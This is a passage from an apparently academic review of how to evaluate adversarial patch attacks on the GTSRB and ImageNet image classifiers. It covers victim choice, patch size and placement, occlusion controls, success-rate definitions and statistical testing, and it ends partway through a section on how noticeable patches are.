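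ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows objects from several classes, and this can inflate the success rate of untargeted attacks. GTSRB mostly avoids this problem. For example, a photograph of a desk might be labelled "computer keyboard" although a mouse is also visible. If a patch covers the keyboard and the classifier predicts "mouse", the attack counts as a success even though the prediction is reasonable. Targeted attacks mostly avoid the problem too, if the target isn't already in the picture. In untargeted tests, the occlusion control shows how often covering the main object is enough to change the prediction.

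One way to choose test images is to take one correctly classified image from each class, which gives 1,000 images on ImageNet. This weights all classes equally and keeps the test set small enough for methods that need a long computation for every image. Using only correctly classified images also prevents the classifier's ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks, which matters much more on ImageNet than on GTSRB. The ResNet-50 that Kazoom and colleagues attacked, a standard ImageNet network, had a clean accuracy of 75.09%, so nearly a quarter of the images would count as successes before the attack began if none were excluded. Their most accurate GTSRB classifier was wrong on only 0.07% of clean images.

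Testing only on correctly classified images tends to favor easier ones, especially when several victim models must all be right. Kazoom and colleagues' ResNet-50 and their ViT-B/16, which had a clean accuracy of 77.95%, are both right on at most 75% of the ImageNet images, and possibly on as few as 53%. On GTSRB, requiring two of their classifiers to be right removes less than 1.3% of the images. The ImageNet sample is therefore much less typical of its dataset than the GTSRB sample.

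One image per class is too few for GTSRB, because with 43 images a single success moves the attack success rate by 2.3 percentage points. Ten per class would give 430 images, and each success would move the rate by about 0.2 points.

### Choosing the victim classifiers

Traffic-sign attacks have long been tested on a few small networks. The 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues traces two of them, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, to a 2017 attack and finds papers still using them in 2022. Reusing the same network makes results easier to compare, but if that network is unusually easy to fool, every new attack on it will look strong.

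In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) tested this worry by comparing three networks designed for traffic signs with five general-purpose ones. They trained all eight for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) with the same settings and an input size of 32 by 32 pixels. They split GTSRB 75.64% to 24.36%, which matches the official split with the merged training set.

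| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Traffic signs | 0.74 | 98.13% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Traffic signs | 16.57 | 98.91% |
| CNN-STN | Traffic signs | 0.86 | 99.43% |
| ResNet18 | General | 11.19 | 99.18% |
| MobileNetV2 | General | 3.50 | 98.36% |
| DenseNet-121 | General | 7.98 | 98.09% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | General | 2.28 | 96.06% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | General | 5.29 | 98.73% |

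The attack finds the most vulnerable areas of a sign and changes their colours to produce a chosen label. Pavlitska and colleagues tested an inconspicuous version, which penalises colourful changes, and a more visible one. They concluded that the sign-specific networks were clearly more vulnerable. For instance, when they trained the networks on the American LISA signs, the inconspicuous attack made GTSRB-CNN classify a stop sign as "speed limit 45" with 79.66% confidence and CNN-STN with 88.64%. ResNet18, DenseNet and EfficientNet also gave the target label, but with only 30.88% to 47.02% confidence. MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both versions.

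This evidence is narrower than the conclusion, since the digital comparison covers only two signs, a stop sign and a 30 limit, and reports each network's label and confidence rather than a success rate over many images. The attack on ResNet18 also succeeded by the standard definition, regardless of the network's confidence. Some of the networks trained on GTSRB mislabelled the sign before any attack. The sign-specific networks also differed greatly from one another. When the researchers printed the visible version and moved a camera towards it, the success rates for the GTSRB-trained networks were 39.14% for LISA-CNN, 4.62% for GTSRB-CNN and 100% for CNN-STN. They didn't run this test on the general-purpose networks.

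More recent results don't show a clear gap between old and new designs. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) attacked four classifiers with patches that follow the edge of a sign. Their best success rate on the old network, a version of GTSRB-CNN, was 84.09%, which is higher than on ResNet50 (80.08%) but lower than on ResNet18 (89.23%) and MobileNetV3 (91.95%). They used TSRD, a Chinese collection with 58 classes, so the results are only indirect evidence about GTSRB.

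Saxena and colleagues compared two networks on GTSRB, a five-layer network with 0.73 million parameters and a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million. An untargeted patch covering 2.4% of the image reduced the small network's accuracy from 97.9% to 76.1% and the ResNet-50's from 99.2% to 76.6%. The two drops are almost the same, but the networks had different input sizes, so the patch had 25 pixels on the small network and 400 on the ResNet-50. The attacker therefore had 16 times as many values to adjust against the ResNet-50, which might have done better if both patches had had the same number of pixels.

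Training can matter as much as architecture. Saxena and colleagues also trained both networks on partly covered signs. Even without the defence it was meant for, this training raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under attack to 80.7% but lowered the small network's to 70.0%.

The choice of victim classifier affects some attack goals more than others, as *ImageNet-Patch* shows on ImageNet. When the patches came from other networks, three classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks lost about as much accuracy as ordinary ones but almost never gave the target label. A test that reported only targeted success would have made them look nearly immune.

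A reasonable set of victims would therefore include an older sign-recognition network, for comparison with earlier papers, a modern convolutional network and a vision transformer. Convolutional networks look for local patterns across an image, while vision transformers cut it into squares and learn how the squares relate. Using the same two modern designs on both datasets removes one difference between the GTSRB and ImageNet results. Papers should report results for each victim separately, because an average can hide a victim on which the ranking of the attacks is reversed.

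### Patch area

The side length of a patch means little without the size of the image. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels on an image of 128 by 128 covers 256 of 16,384 pixels, or 1.6%. On an image of 224 by 224, which has 50,176 pixels, the same patch covers 0.5%. Doubling the side quadruples the area, so sizes that sound close may be far apart:

| Patch on a 224 by 224 image | Pixels covered | Patch area |
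|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 2.0% |
| 50 by 50 | 2,500 | 5.0% |
| 64 by 64 | 4,096 | 8.2% |
| 84 by 84 | 7,056 | 14.1% |

Kazoom and colleagues measured the effect of size by attacking a ResNet on ImageNet with patches of five sizes:

| Patch | Patch area | Any wrong label | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 0.13% | 19.32% | 5.45% |
| 16 by 16 | 0.5% | 80.21% | 67.54% |
| 32 by 32 | 2.0% | 97.75% | 93.79% |
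| 64 by 64 | 8.2% | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 128 by 128 | 32.7% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

Most of the increase in success comes before the patch covers 1% of the image. From 64 by 64 pixels upwards, the attack almost always works, so a test at that size can't show whether another method is stronger. Kazoom and colleagues rank their method against others at that size. A smaller patch would separate the strong methods better, though some weaker ones might fail altogether. Testing at several sizes avoids guessing the right one in advance.

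The lowest attack success rate in this table, 19.32%, needs some caution. In the main text, an attack succeeds only if the image gets the target label, but in the appendix, which contains this test, any wrong label counts. By the appendix's definition, the rate is lower than their ResNet-50's error rate on clean images, which was roughly 25%. They may have left out the images that the classifier already got wrong, but they don't say so.

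Matching the share of the image that a patch covers also doesn't ensure that it hides the same share of the object in both datasets. The example record in the larger Hugging Face copy of GTSRB is an image 31 pixels wide and high, and the sign in it spans about 20 pixels each way, so the sign's bounding box takes up about 42% of the image. A patch that covers 8.2% of the image would cover about a fifth of that box if it lay entirely on the sign. A patch that covers the same share of an ImageNet photograph might miss the main object.

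### Placement

Position can make more difference than anything else about a patch. Kazoom and colleagues tested their patches on three vision transformers trained on GTSRB. They put each patch at the peak of a Grad-CAM map, in the centre of the image or at a random position:

| Victim | Patch | Grad-CAM peak | Centre | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 32 by 32 | 89.54% | 41.51% | 1.30% |
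| ViT-B/32 | 32 by 32 | 97.12% | 95.09% | 11.08% |
| ViT-L/14 | 32 by 32 | 90.89% | 56.02% | 13.87% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64 by 64 | 98.51% | 77.01% | 3.71% |
| ViT-B/32 | 64 by 64 | 94.96% | 93.21% | 36.25% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64 by 64 | 97.02% | 96.26% | 13.65% |

On ViT-B/16, the smaller patch succeeded about 69 times as often at the Grad-CAM peak as at a random position. If one method in a comparison used Grad-CAM and another used random positions, the difference in their success rates could be due more to the positions than to the patches.

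No patch position is best for every victim. On ImageNet, the 32 by 32 patch fooled ViT-B/32 in 98.01% of cases when placed at the centre, but in only 33.39% at the Grad-CAM peak. This is possibly because the network divides the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, and a centred patch fills one of them completely. Elsewhere, the patch usually overlaps two or four squares. This doesn't explain the 97.12% success rate at the Grad-CAM peak on GTSRB, so other factors must matter too.

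Some of Kazoom and colleagues' ImageNet figures also seem to conflict. For 64 by 64 patches on ViT-B/16, one table lists 79.89% at the centre and 87.91% at random positions, but their test of the loss terms lists 99.89% and 97.91%. The two set-ups appear to be the same, since the clean accuracy and Grad-CAM result are identical. The exact size of the placement effect on ImageNet is therefore uncertain.

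Researchers can handle placement fairly in two ways. They can give every method the same positions, which isolates the quality of the patch's pattern. Saxena and colleagues do this in their comparison of defences, using the same 2,000 images and patch positions throughout. Alternatively, they can let each method choose its own positions and count that choice as part of the method, including any computing and classifier access it requires. The second approach suits methods such as Dutta and Zhang's, which looks for places where changes are hard to see and would lose much of its purpose if researchers fixed the position.

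Running both tests shows where an advantage comes from. If method A beats method B with its own placement but not at shared positions, A mainly has a better way of choosing positions, which B could adopt. Researchers should also compare patches made for the same range of positions. If a test uses only one corner, a patch made for that corner has an advantage over a universal patch that has to work anywhere.

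#### Separating the pattern from the covering

Saxena and colleagues put a plain black square of 9 by 9 pixels, about 7.9% of the image, at different positions on GTSRB images. Near the border, the square reduced their small network's accuracy by about 3%. At the four positions over the centre, the error rate rose to between 50% and 59%. A 64 by 64 patch on a 224 by 224 image covers almost the same share, so an untargeted success rate of 50% at the centre might come just from covering part of the image.

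The 64 by 64 patch that Kazoom and colleagues placed at the centre of GTSRB images may have succeeded partly by hiding the sign. On ViT-B/16, the success rate was 77.01%, but their separate figure for the target label was only 24.67%. If the definitions in their appendix apply here, about half of the attacks produced a wrong label other than the attacker's target. Hiding the sign could be expected to cause such errors, but without an occlusion control it's impossible to tell how many it caused.

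A physical test provides similar evidence. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) fixed printed patches to a stop sign in front of a small robotic car. At 30 centimetres, three large optimised patches lowered the detector's confidence by 0.32 to 0.36, while a plain white square of the same size lowered it by 0.27. At 60 centimetres, a black square had a bigger effect than any of the three patches. The test used a detector rather than a classifier, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to GTSRB. The results do show that including a control, which takes almost no extra work, can change how a result is interpreted.

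### Budget and tuning

Attacks usually get stronger with more computation, so each method needs the same opportunity to succeed. Ji and colleagues tried to ensure this when they compared their edge patches on a ResNet18 with PGD, the Google patch of Brown and colleagues, and ShadowAttack, a black-box method that uses shadows. They gave all four attacks the same number of epochs, batch size and query budget, and tested them on the same 265 images. Every victim model had classified these images correctly, and they included five from each of 53 TSRD classes. The edge patches did about as well as PGD and ShadowAttack, and all three beat the Google patch.

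The matched budget makes this result more informative than figures from separate papers, but other differences remain. The Google patch covered 3.5% of the image (24 by 24 pixels on a 128 by 128 image). The edge patches covered just under 10% on average, according to Ji and colleagues, and PGD wasn't confined to a patch. The Google patch may have performed worse because it was smaller. Some of the test images also came from the training set, so the victim models had probably been trained on them.

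The amount of computation in an epoch also differs between methods. In each step, Ji and colleagues' generator tries four altered versions of an image, with small changes in rotation, size and brightness, and computes several measures of colour and texture. A basic PGD step needs only one gradient. Giving every method the same number of steps is a useful limit, but it doesn't equalise the computation they use.

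#### Access, goals and targets

A comparison should group methods by the attacker's access to the target model, and the budget for black-box methods has to include the number of queries. Methods that use a second classifier to choose the patch's position or to make the patch should all use the same one.

The attacks also have to share the same goal. Researchers can run a targeted method in an untargeted test and count any wrong label as a success, but this puts the method at a disadvantage because it optimizes for one particular wrong label. It's better to replace its loss with an untargeted one where the design allows it.

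In a targeted test, some labels are easier to reach than others. For example, a 30 speed limit sign looks much more like a 50 sign than a stop sign. All methods should therefore aim at the same targets, chosen before anyone sees the results. *ImageNet-Patch* uses ten target classes and leaves out images of the target class when making each patch. The test should also exclude those images, because otherwise a classifier that labels them correctly would count as fooled.

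#### Restarts and stopping

Many attacks start from a random pattern and sometimes get stuck, so researchers may run them several times and keep the best result. If a single run succeeds on 40% of images and the runs are independent, at least one of three runs will succeed on 78% of images (1 − 0.6³). A method run three times can look almost twice as strong as an equally good method run once.

The stopping rule can have a similar effect. Over 100 epochs, the success rate of Ji and colleagues' attack on GTSRB-CNN ranged from 31.44% to 84.09%. They report both ends of the range, but reporting only the highest rate would mean using the test images to choose the result. It is safer to choose the final version of a universal patch or generator on separate images and then test it once. An attack that makes a new patch for each image doesn't have this problem, because the attacker can check whether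 that patch works and stop when it does.

The step limit also has to be high enough. Saxena and colleagues gave their attack 100 steps, while Karmon and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 for a single image. An accuracy of about 76% after 100 steps could mean that the classifier resists patches fairly well or that the attack needed more steps. A plot of success against the number of steps would help show which, because the curve should flatten once more steps no longer help.

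#### Tuning effort

*ImageNet-Patch* warns that patch attacks need careful tuning and that poor settings can make a classifier look more robust than it is. The need for tuning tends to favour the newest method in a comparison, because its inventors have usually spent months adjusting it but run the older methods with their published settings. Ji and colleagues, for example, tried several widths for their own edge patches but mostly used the recommended settings for the other three attacks. Those settings came from other datasets and may not suit TSRD.

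Giving every method the same number of trial settings would reduce this bias. The trials need their own images, separate from the test set. During the online stage of the GTSRB competition, a few teams submitted so many versions that they were in effect tuning their classifiers to the test set. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011) explain in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* that they then limited each team to ten submissions and would allow only three to five in future.

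### A protocol for both datasets

The protocol below combines these choices. Some of the numbers, such as ten targets and 20 trial settings, are compromises between precision and computing time, and other values would be defensible if every method shared them. Each test image has one target label, assigned in advance, so a method that makes a new patch for every image needs only one targeted run per image. A universal method makes ten patches, one for each target, and tests each patch on the images assigned to its target.

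All patches go onto a canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, so the attacker has the same number of pixels to work with against every victim. If a victim takes smaller inputs, as GTSRB-CNN does, its normal processing shrinks the patched image, and white-box attackers can compute gradients through this step.

| Choice | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training the victims | Original set of 26,640 images | Published weights, trained on the standard training set |
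| Making and tuning patches | The other 12,569 labelled images, divided by whole tracks into one part for making and one for tuning | Validation images outside the test sample, divided in the same way |
| Test images | 430 from the official test set, ten per class | 1,000 from the validation set, one per class |
| Selection | At random among images that every victim classifies correctly; report how many images this rule excludes | Same |
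| Preparing images | Resize the whole image to 224 by 224, then add the patch | Shorter side to 256, crop the central 224 by 224, then add the patch |
| Victims | GTSRB-CNN, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, reported separately | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, reported separately |
| Patch sizes | 16 by 16, 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 (0.5%, 2.0% and 8.2%) | Same |
| Shared positions | One random position per image and one Grad-CAM peak from a classifier that isn't a victim | Same |
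| Own positions | A separate run in which each method places its patch, with the extra access and computing recorded | Same |
| Controls | A plain grey square and, where a method uses one, the unaltered seed patch, at the same positions | Same |
| Goals | Untargeted and targeted tests, reported separately | Same |
| Targets | Ten classes fixed in advance, one assigned to each image, never its true label | Same |
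| Access | Separate rankings for white-box, semi-white-box and black-box methods | Same |
| Budget | The same maximum number of steps or queries and the same number of restarts within each access group, with success plotted against steps | Same |
| Stopping | Image-specific attacks stop at the first success; universal patches and generators are chosen on the tuning images | Same |
| Tuning | 20 trial settings per method, including the published ones, then no further changes | Same |

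## Measuring attack success

One test of a patch can give several success rates, depending on which images the researchers count and what they accept as a success. Suppose a test has 1,000 images, and the victim classifier labels 780 of them correctly before the attack. With the patch added, it mislabels 560 of those 780. Patches occasionally correct errors by accident, and this one corrects 10 of the other 220. The classifier gives the attacker's target label to 400 images, including 330 of the 780.

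| | Right with the patch | Target label with the patch | Another wrong label with the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the patch | 220 | 330 | 230 | 780 |
| Wrong without the patch | 10 | 70 | 140 | 220 |
| Total | 230 | 400 | 370 | 1,000 |

### Five figures from one attack

Papers use at least five quantities to describe an attack's success. In the formulas below, `#` means "the number of images for which", and `N` is the number of test images. An image is clean-correct if the victim labels it correctly without the patch.

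| Quantity | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted ASR, all images | `#(f(x') ≠ y) / N` | 770 / 1,000 = 77.0% |
| Untargeted ASR, clean-correct images | `#(f(x) = y and f(x') ≠ y) / #(f(x) = y)` | 560 / 780 = 71.8% |
| Fall in accuracy | `(#(f(x) = y) - #(f(x') = y)) / N` | (780 - 230) / 1,000 = 55 points |
| Targeted ASR, all images | `#(f(x') = t) / N` | 400 / 1,000 = 40.0% |
| Targeted ASR, clean-correct images | `#(f(x) = y and f(x') = t) / #(f(x) = y)` | 330 / 780 = 42.3% |

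The untargeted rate on all images is the highest because it includes 210 images that the victim model got wrong both with and without the patch. A patch that did nothing would score 22% by this measure.

The error rate on all images includes mistakes the network makes without a patch, so attacks that lower accuracy by similar amounts can have very different error rates. Saxena and colleagues' patches lowered their small network's accuracy on GTSRB by 21.8 points, from 97.9% to 76.1%. The ready-made patches of *ImageNet-Patch* lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy by 22.8 points, from 69.7% to 46.9%. With the patches applied, the error rates on all images were 23.9% and 53.1%, respectively.

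Counting all images can even reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. The same ImageNet patches lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 38.5% for a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks. Its error rate under attack, 61.5%, is higher than GoogLeNet's, although its accuracy fell by only 15 points.

The fall in accuracy leaves out the victim's ordinary mistakes, but it can't be larger than the clean accuracy, so a perfect attack would score 78 points on the victim in the example and 99.9 points on the best GTSRB classifiers. Yuan and Zhang use the same idea in their "attack gain", the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it. This suits their tests because some camera angles are hard for a classifier even without a patch.

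The rates among clean-correct images can range from 0 to 100% for every victim. Dutta and Zhang define their targeted success rate this way. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar-image recognition, defines the untargeted version and notes that researchers have called it the fooling rate, the attack success rate and the error rate. However, each victim has its own set of clean-correct images, so two victims may be tested on images of different difficulty. The protocol in the previous section avoids this by using only images that every victim classifies correctly. All three untargeted quantities are then equal, and so are both targeted ones.

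The best main figures for comparing attacks are the success rates among clean-correct images, here 71.8% untargeted and 42.3% targeted. Papers should also give accuracy on the whole test set without and with the patch (78% and 23%), because someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier needs to know how often it will be right, whatever causes the errors. It would be even better to print the six counts in the first table, because readers can calculate all five quantities from them.

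Readers can't always tell from a paper's formula what the researchers measured. Some of the success rates that Kazoom and colleagues report are too low to fit their own formula, such as 2.66% on an ImageNet ViT-B/16 that mislabels 22.05% of the images without any patch. They also define "target-class success" in two ways. The appendix defines it as the share of attacked images that get the target label, while the main text uses the share of patches that get the target label when a separate classifier is run on the patch alone. A patch that looks like the target could count as a success under the main text's definition without ever fooling the attacked model.

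#### Several attempts at one image

Another choice is whether to count an attack on an image as successful when only one of many attempts works. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, moved patches from *ImageNet-Patch* across each image in steps of two pixels and recorded a ResNet-50's prediction at each position. At random positions, a 50 by 50 pixel patch aimed at "plate" changed the predicted label of 39% of the images that the model classified correctly without a patch. For 84% of those images, at least one position worked. When they shrank the patch to 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, at least one position still worked for 69%.

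The higher figures are for an attacker who can try thousands of positions and keep the best, so they aren't comparable with a method's success at one position per image. Kimhi and colleagues also report the share of images that the patch fools at more than a given fraction of positions, which distinguishes patches that work almost anywhere from those that work only at a few positions.

Weak attacks may need a finer measure than success or failure. *ImageNet-Patch* also counts how often the target label is among the attacked model's five highest-ranked labels. On GoogLeNet, the target came first for 9.0% of the images and was in the top five for 32.6%. The patches therefore often came close to working, although confirming this requires checking how often the target is in the top five without a patch.

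### Controls for covering the image

A plain grey square is the simplest occlusion control because it hides the same pixels as the patch and adds very little pattern. If a grey square flips 60 of the 780 clean-correct images in the example, occlusion accounts for 7.7 points of the 71.8% success rate, which leaves 64.1 points attributable to the attack.

Subtracting the control's error rate from the patch's can make an attack look weaker than it is when the control itself causes many errors. This could happen on GTSRB, where the central masks used by Saxena and colleagues caused errors on 50% to 59% of the images. Suppose a model correctly classifies 1,000 unaltered signs. A blank square makes it misclassify 550 of them, and a patch in the same place makes it misclassify 950, including those 550. Subtraction gives 40 percentage points. But the model still classified only 450 signs correctly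 with the blank square, and the patch caused errors on 400 of those, or 89%.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, therefore count only the images that the victim still gets right under a matching grey patch. Their paper is about detecting people, but the method works equally well for classifiers:

`conditional ASR = #(right with grey patch, wrong with adversarial patch) / #(right with grey patch)`

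In the 780-image example, the classifier still labels 720 of the clean-correct images correctly when the grey square is added. If the adversarial patch flips all 60 of the others, it flips 500 of these 720, so the conditional rate is 69.4%.

Subtracting the control's rate shows how much an attacker gains by using a designed pattern instead of plain tape, while the conditional rate shows how often the pattern succeeds on images that the victim model classifies correctly despite the covering. The conditional rate has a practical drawback, because the set of remaining images differs between models and may be small. For one model that Liang and colleagues tested, only 305 of 999 street images remained. It is safest to report the raw rate, the control's rate and the conditional rate together.

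The control has to match the patch in size as well as position. Saxena and colleagues used blank masks more than three times as large as their adversarial patches, so the errors with those masks don't show how much of the patches' damage came from covering part of the image. If an attack picks its position from many candidates, the control's position should be picked from the same candidates in the same way, or else the attack has more chances to succeed.

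#### Noise, seeds and real objects

Unrestricted patches tend to be colourful and full of sharp contrasts, which could confuse a classifier even without optimisation. A patch of random noise tests for this, which a grey square can't do. In *ImageNet-Patch*, the correlation between classifiers' clean accuracy and their accuracy with patches was 0.99 for random patches and 0.85 for optimised ones. Clean accuracy therefore largely predicted the damage from random patches, while the optimised patches exploited weaknesses that clean accuracy doesn't capture as well.

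Tests of methods that start from an ordinary picture, such as PS-GAN, also need the unaltered seed patch as a control, because the seed alone may cause misclassification. A scrawl, for example, hides part of the sign and adds lines that might resemble a digit. The method's contribution is the difference in success rate between the finished patch and the seed.

Masked PGD and IAP (Dutta and Zhang) start from the image's own pixels and may leave most of the content visible. A grey square would be too strong a control for them because it hides everything beneath it. A better control changes the same pixels randomly, by the same average amount as the attack does.

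For a targeted attack, the tester should also paste in a real picture of the target object for comparison. An image that contains a toaster arguably deserves the label "toaster", so a patch that merely resembles a toaster doesn't expose much of a flaw. Brown and colleagues used a picture of a toaster for this comparison. On GTSRB, the equivalent is a small picture of the target sign, pasted over part of the real one. If that works nearly as often as the adversarial patch, the classifier may be labelling the more visible of the two signs.

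### Chance and the weight of an error

GTSRB has 43 labels and ImageNet has 1,000, so a classifier that picked labels at random would be wrong on 97.7% of GTSRB images and 99.9% of ImageNet images. It would pick a particular target label 2.3% of the time on GTSRB and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet. A targeted success rate of 2% is therefore no better than chance on GTSRB but 20 times the chance rate on ImageNet.

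Real classifiers don't choose at random when they make mistakes. They often move to a label that resembles the right one, which makes some untargeted successes on ImageNet rather easy. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, began with 19,025 images that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. They altered these images to fool one classifier and collected 289,244 cases in which the altered image also fooled another. In 71% of the cases, the new label was among the five that the fooled classifier had ranked highest for the original image. (The count that they print, 215,717, would be nearer 75%.)

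The pattern was especially strong for dogs and their relatives. When the original image showed a canine, the wrong label was another canine class 84.6% of the time. A random wrong label would be canine about 13% of the time, since 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are canine. Ozbulak and colleagues changed the whole image slightly instead of adding a patch. Their percentages might not hold for patches, because a strong local pattern may push the classifier further from the right answer, but they are a good reason to look at which wrong labels an attack produces.

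Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether confusing two brown dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign. Confusing similar classes is usually a minor error on ImageNet, but similar signs in GTSRB can require very different behaviour. Saxena and colleagues point out that speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits hidden. A car that reads 30 as 80, however, may drive dangerously fast. The direction of the error also matters, because a car that reads 80 as 30 would drive too slowly, which carries other risks.

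Reporting success by class pair would show these differences. Each entry would give the number of images of one class that the patch made the model classify as another, with "30 read as 80" counted separately from "80 read as 30". However, GTSRB has 1,806 such ordered pairs and ImageNet has 999,000, so nearly all the entries would be empty in a test of normal size. Grouping the classes is a workable compromise. For GTSRB, a tester could list every pair of speed limits and put the other signs into a few groups, such as warnings and prohibitions. For ImageNet, Ozbulak and colleagues published a version of the class hierarchy that makes it easy to count errors between groups, such as dogs classified as vehicles.

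Averages can also hide differences between classes. *SAIPAS* calculates a rate for each class and then averages the classes, which gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. For example, 651 of Saxena and colleagues' 2,000 GTSRB images show one of the benchmark's eight speed limits. An attack that succeeds on 90% of the speed-limit images and 50% of the others would have a success rate of 63.0% over all the images, but 57.4% when averaged over the 43 classes. The protocol uses the same number of clean-correct images from each class, which makes the two averages identical.

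### How precise a success rate is

A success rate from a limited set of images is an estimate, so it needs a margin of error. The simplest formula for a 95% interval is `p ± 1.96 √(p(1 - p)/n)`, where `p` is the success rate and `n` is the number of images. It fails near 100%, where many patch attacks end up. If an attack succeeds on all 430 images of a GTSRB test, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the rate were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this:

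`(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)`

with `z = 1.96`. For 430 successes out of 430, it runs from 99.1% to 100%. For the 560 successes out of 780 in the example, it runs from 68.5% to 74.8%. Brown and colleagues used 400 images for each point in their main comparison, so a rate near 50% had a margin of about five points either way.

#### Telling 97% from 99%

When two methods score 97% and 99%, the difference may look trivial, but the weaker one fails three times as often. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test items that such a comparison needs. He wrote it for tests of language models, but it applies to any set of items that two systems attempt. For attacks that give one fixed result per image, it reduces to

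`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²`

where `δ` is the difference to detect, here 0.02, and `V` is the variance of the difference between the two methods' results on a single image. The constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

If the two methods fail independently, `V` is 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.039, and the test needs about 765 images. If the weaker method also fails on every image where the stronger one fails, `V` falls to 0.0196 and about 385 images are enough. The 1,000 ImageNet images in the protocol are enough in either case. The 430 GTSRB images are enough in the second case, but if the failures are independent, they would reveal the difference only about 56% of the time.

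#### Comparing methods on the same images

Using the same images for both methods helps only if the analysis takes the pairing into account. McNemar's test does this by ignoring every image on which the methods have the same result. Suppose that method A succeeds on 560 of 780 images and method B on 530:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 500 | 60 |
| A fails | 30 | 190 |

If the methods were equally good, the 90 images on which they differ should split roughly evenly. The test statistic is `(60 - 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10`, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.16% of the time. Treating the two rates as coming from separate sets of images would put that figure at about 10%, which most researchers wouldn't accept as evidence of a difference. Pairing removes the variation from some images being easy for both methods. When the methods differ on only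 a few images, perhaps fewer than 25, an exact version of the test based on coin-toss probabilities is safer.

#### Many pictures of one sign

These calculations assume that the images are independent, which is not true of GTSRB because it has 30 views of each sign. A patch that fools the classifier on one view of a faded sign will probably fool it on the next.

A common approximation of the number of independent observations divides the number of images by `1 + (m - 1)ρ`, where `m` is the number of images per sign and `ρ` is the correlation between results on the same sign. The studies covered here don't report `ρ` for these attacks, so this example uses 0.5 for illustration. One image of each of the 421 signs in the official test set gives 421 independent observations. Five of each give 2,105 images, equivalent to about 702 independent observations. Using all 12,630 test images raises that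 only to about 815, because images beyond the first few of each sign add very little information.

Miller found a similar effect in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but accounting for shared passages raised it to 1.34.

A tester can allow for repeated signs by resampling whole signs instead of single images:

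1. Draw 421 signs at random from the 421 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the tested images of each sign drawn and calculate the success rate, or the difference between two methods.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Kimhi and colleagues also resample to get their intervals, but by single image, which is reasonable for ImageNet because its photographs are mostly unrelated.

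Resampling by sign is hard on GTSRB because the official test files have no track numbers. Even the protocol's 430 images will include several of the same sign. A class with only nine signs in the whole benchmark, the minimum for inclusion, would have just two or three in the test set, and the tester has to take ten images of them. One solution is to swap two of the protocol's sets. The attackers would make and tune their patches on the official test images, and the tester would use the 12,569 labelled images that the victims never saw in training, which can be grouped by track. The results would be less directly comparable with older papers, but their margins of error would account for repeated images of the same sign.

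#### Repeating the attack

Testing a patch on more images can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from making the patch. A universal patch comes from one search with one random start, and a generator comes from one training run. Suppose five patches, made by the same method from different random starts, succeed on 88%, 91%, 93%, 94% and 97% of 1,000 images. The 93% patch alone would have a margin of error of less than two points, but that margin covers only how well this one patch would do on other images. The average for the method is 92.6%, with a margin of error of about four points either way.

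The target label can also have a large effect. Dutta and Zhang repeated their face-recognition tests with three target identities. GDPA's success rate on one victim model averaged 72.4%, with a spread of 12.6 points. Masked PGD's success rate on another averaged 67.1%, with a spread of 10.8 points. Their ImageNet comparison used only one target, "toaster", so it can't show whether the ranking would be the same for other labels. The protocol has ten targets, so a report can give the success rate for each one as well as the average.

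Finally, a large comparison produces some significant differences by chance. Ten methods make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, tests every pair and can apply Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 45, the next with 0.05 divided by 44, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. The McNemar result above had a p-value of 0.0016. It would be convincing if A and B were the only methods, but as the smallest of 45 p-values it would exceed the limit of 0.0011.

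## Measuring how noticeable a patch is

A computer can check whether an attack succeeded by comparing two labels, but whether a patch is noticeable depends on people. Papers often use a formula instead of testing people, or don't measure noticeability at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, looked at 20 papers whose attacks on real objects were supposed to look natural or escape notice. Eleven had no experiment to support this, and only five had tested it on people.

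### Invisible, ordinary or faithful to the seed

Papers do not always define "realistic", "stealthy" or "high-fidelity" when they use these words to describe patches. The words can refer to three different properties, and each property needs its own comparison.

| Property | Methods that aim at it | What to compare the patch with | What to ask people |
|---|---|---|---|
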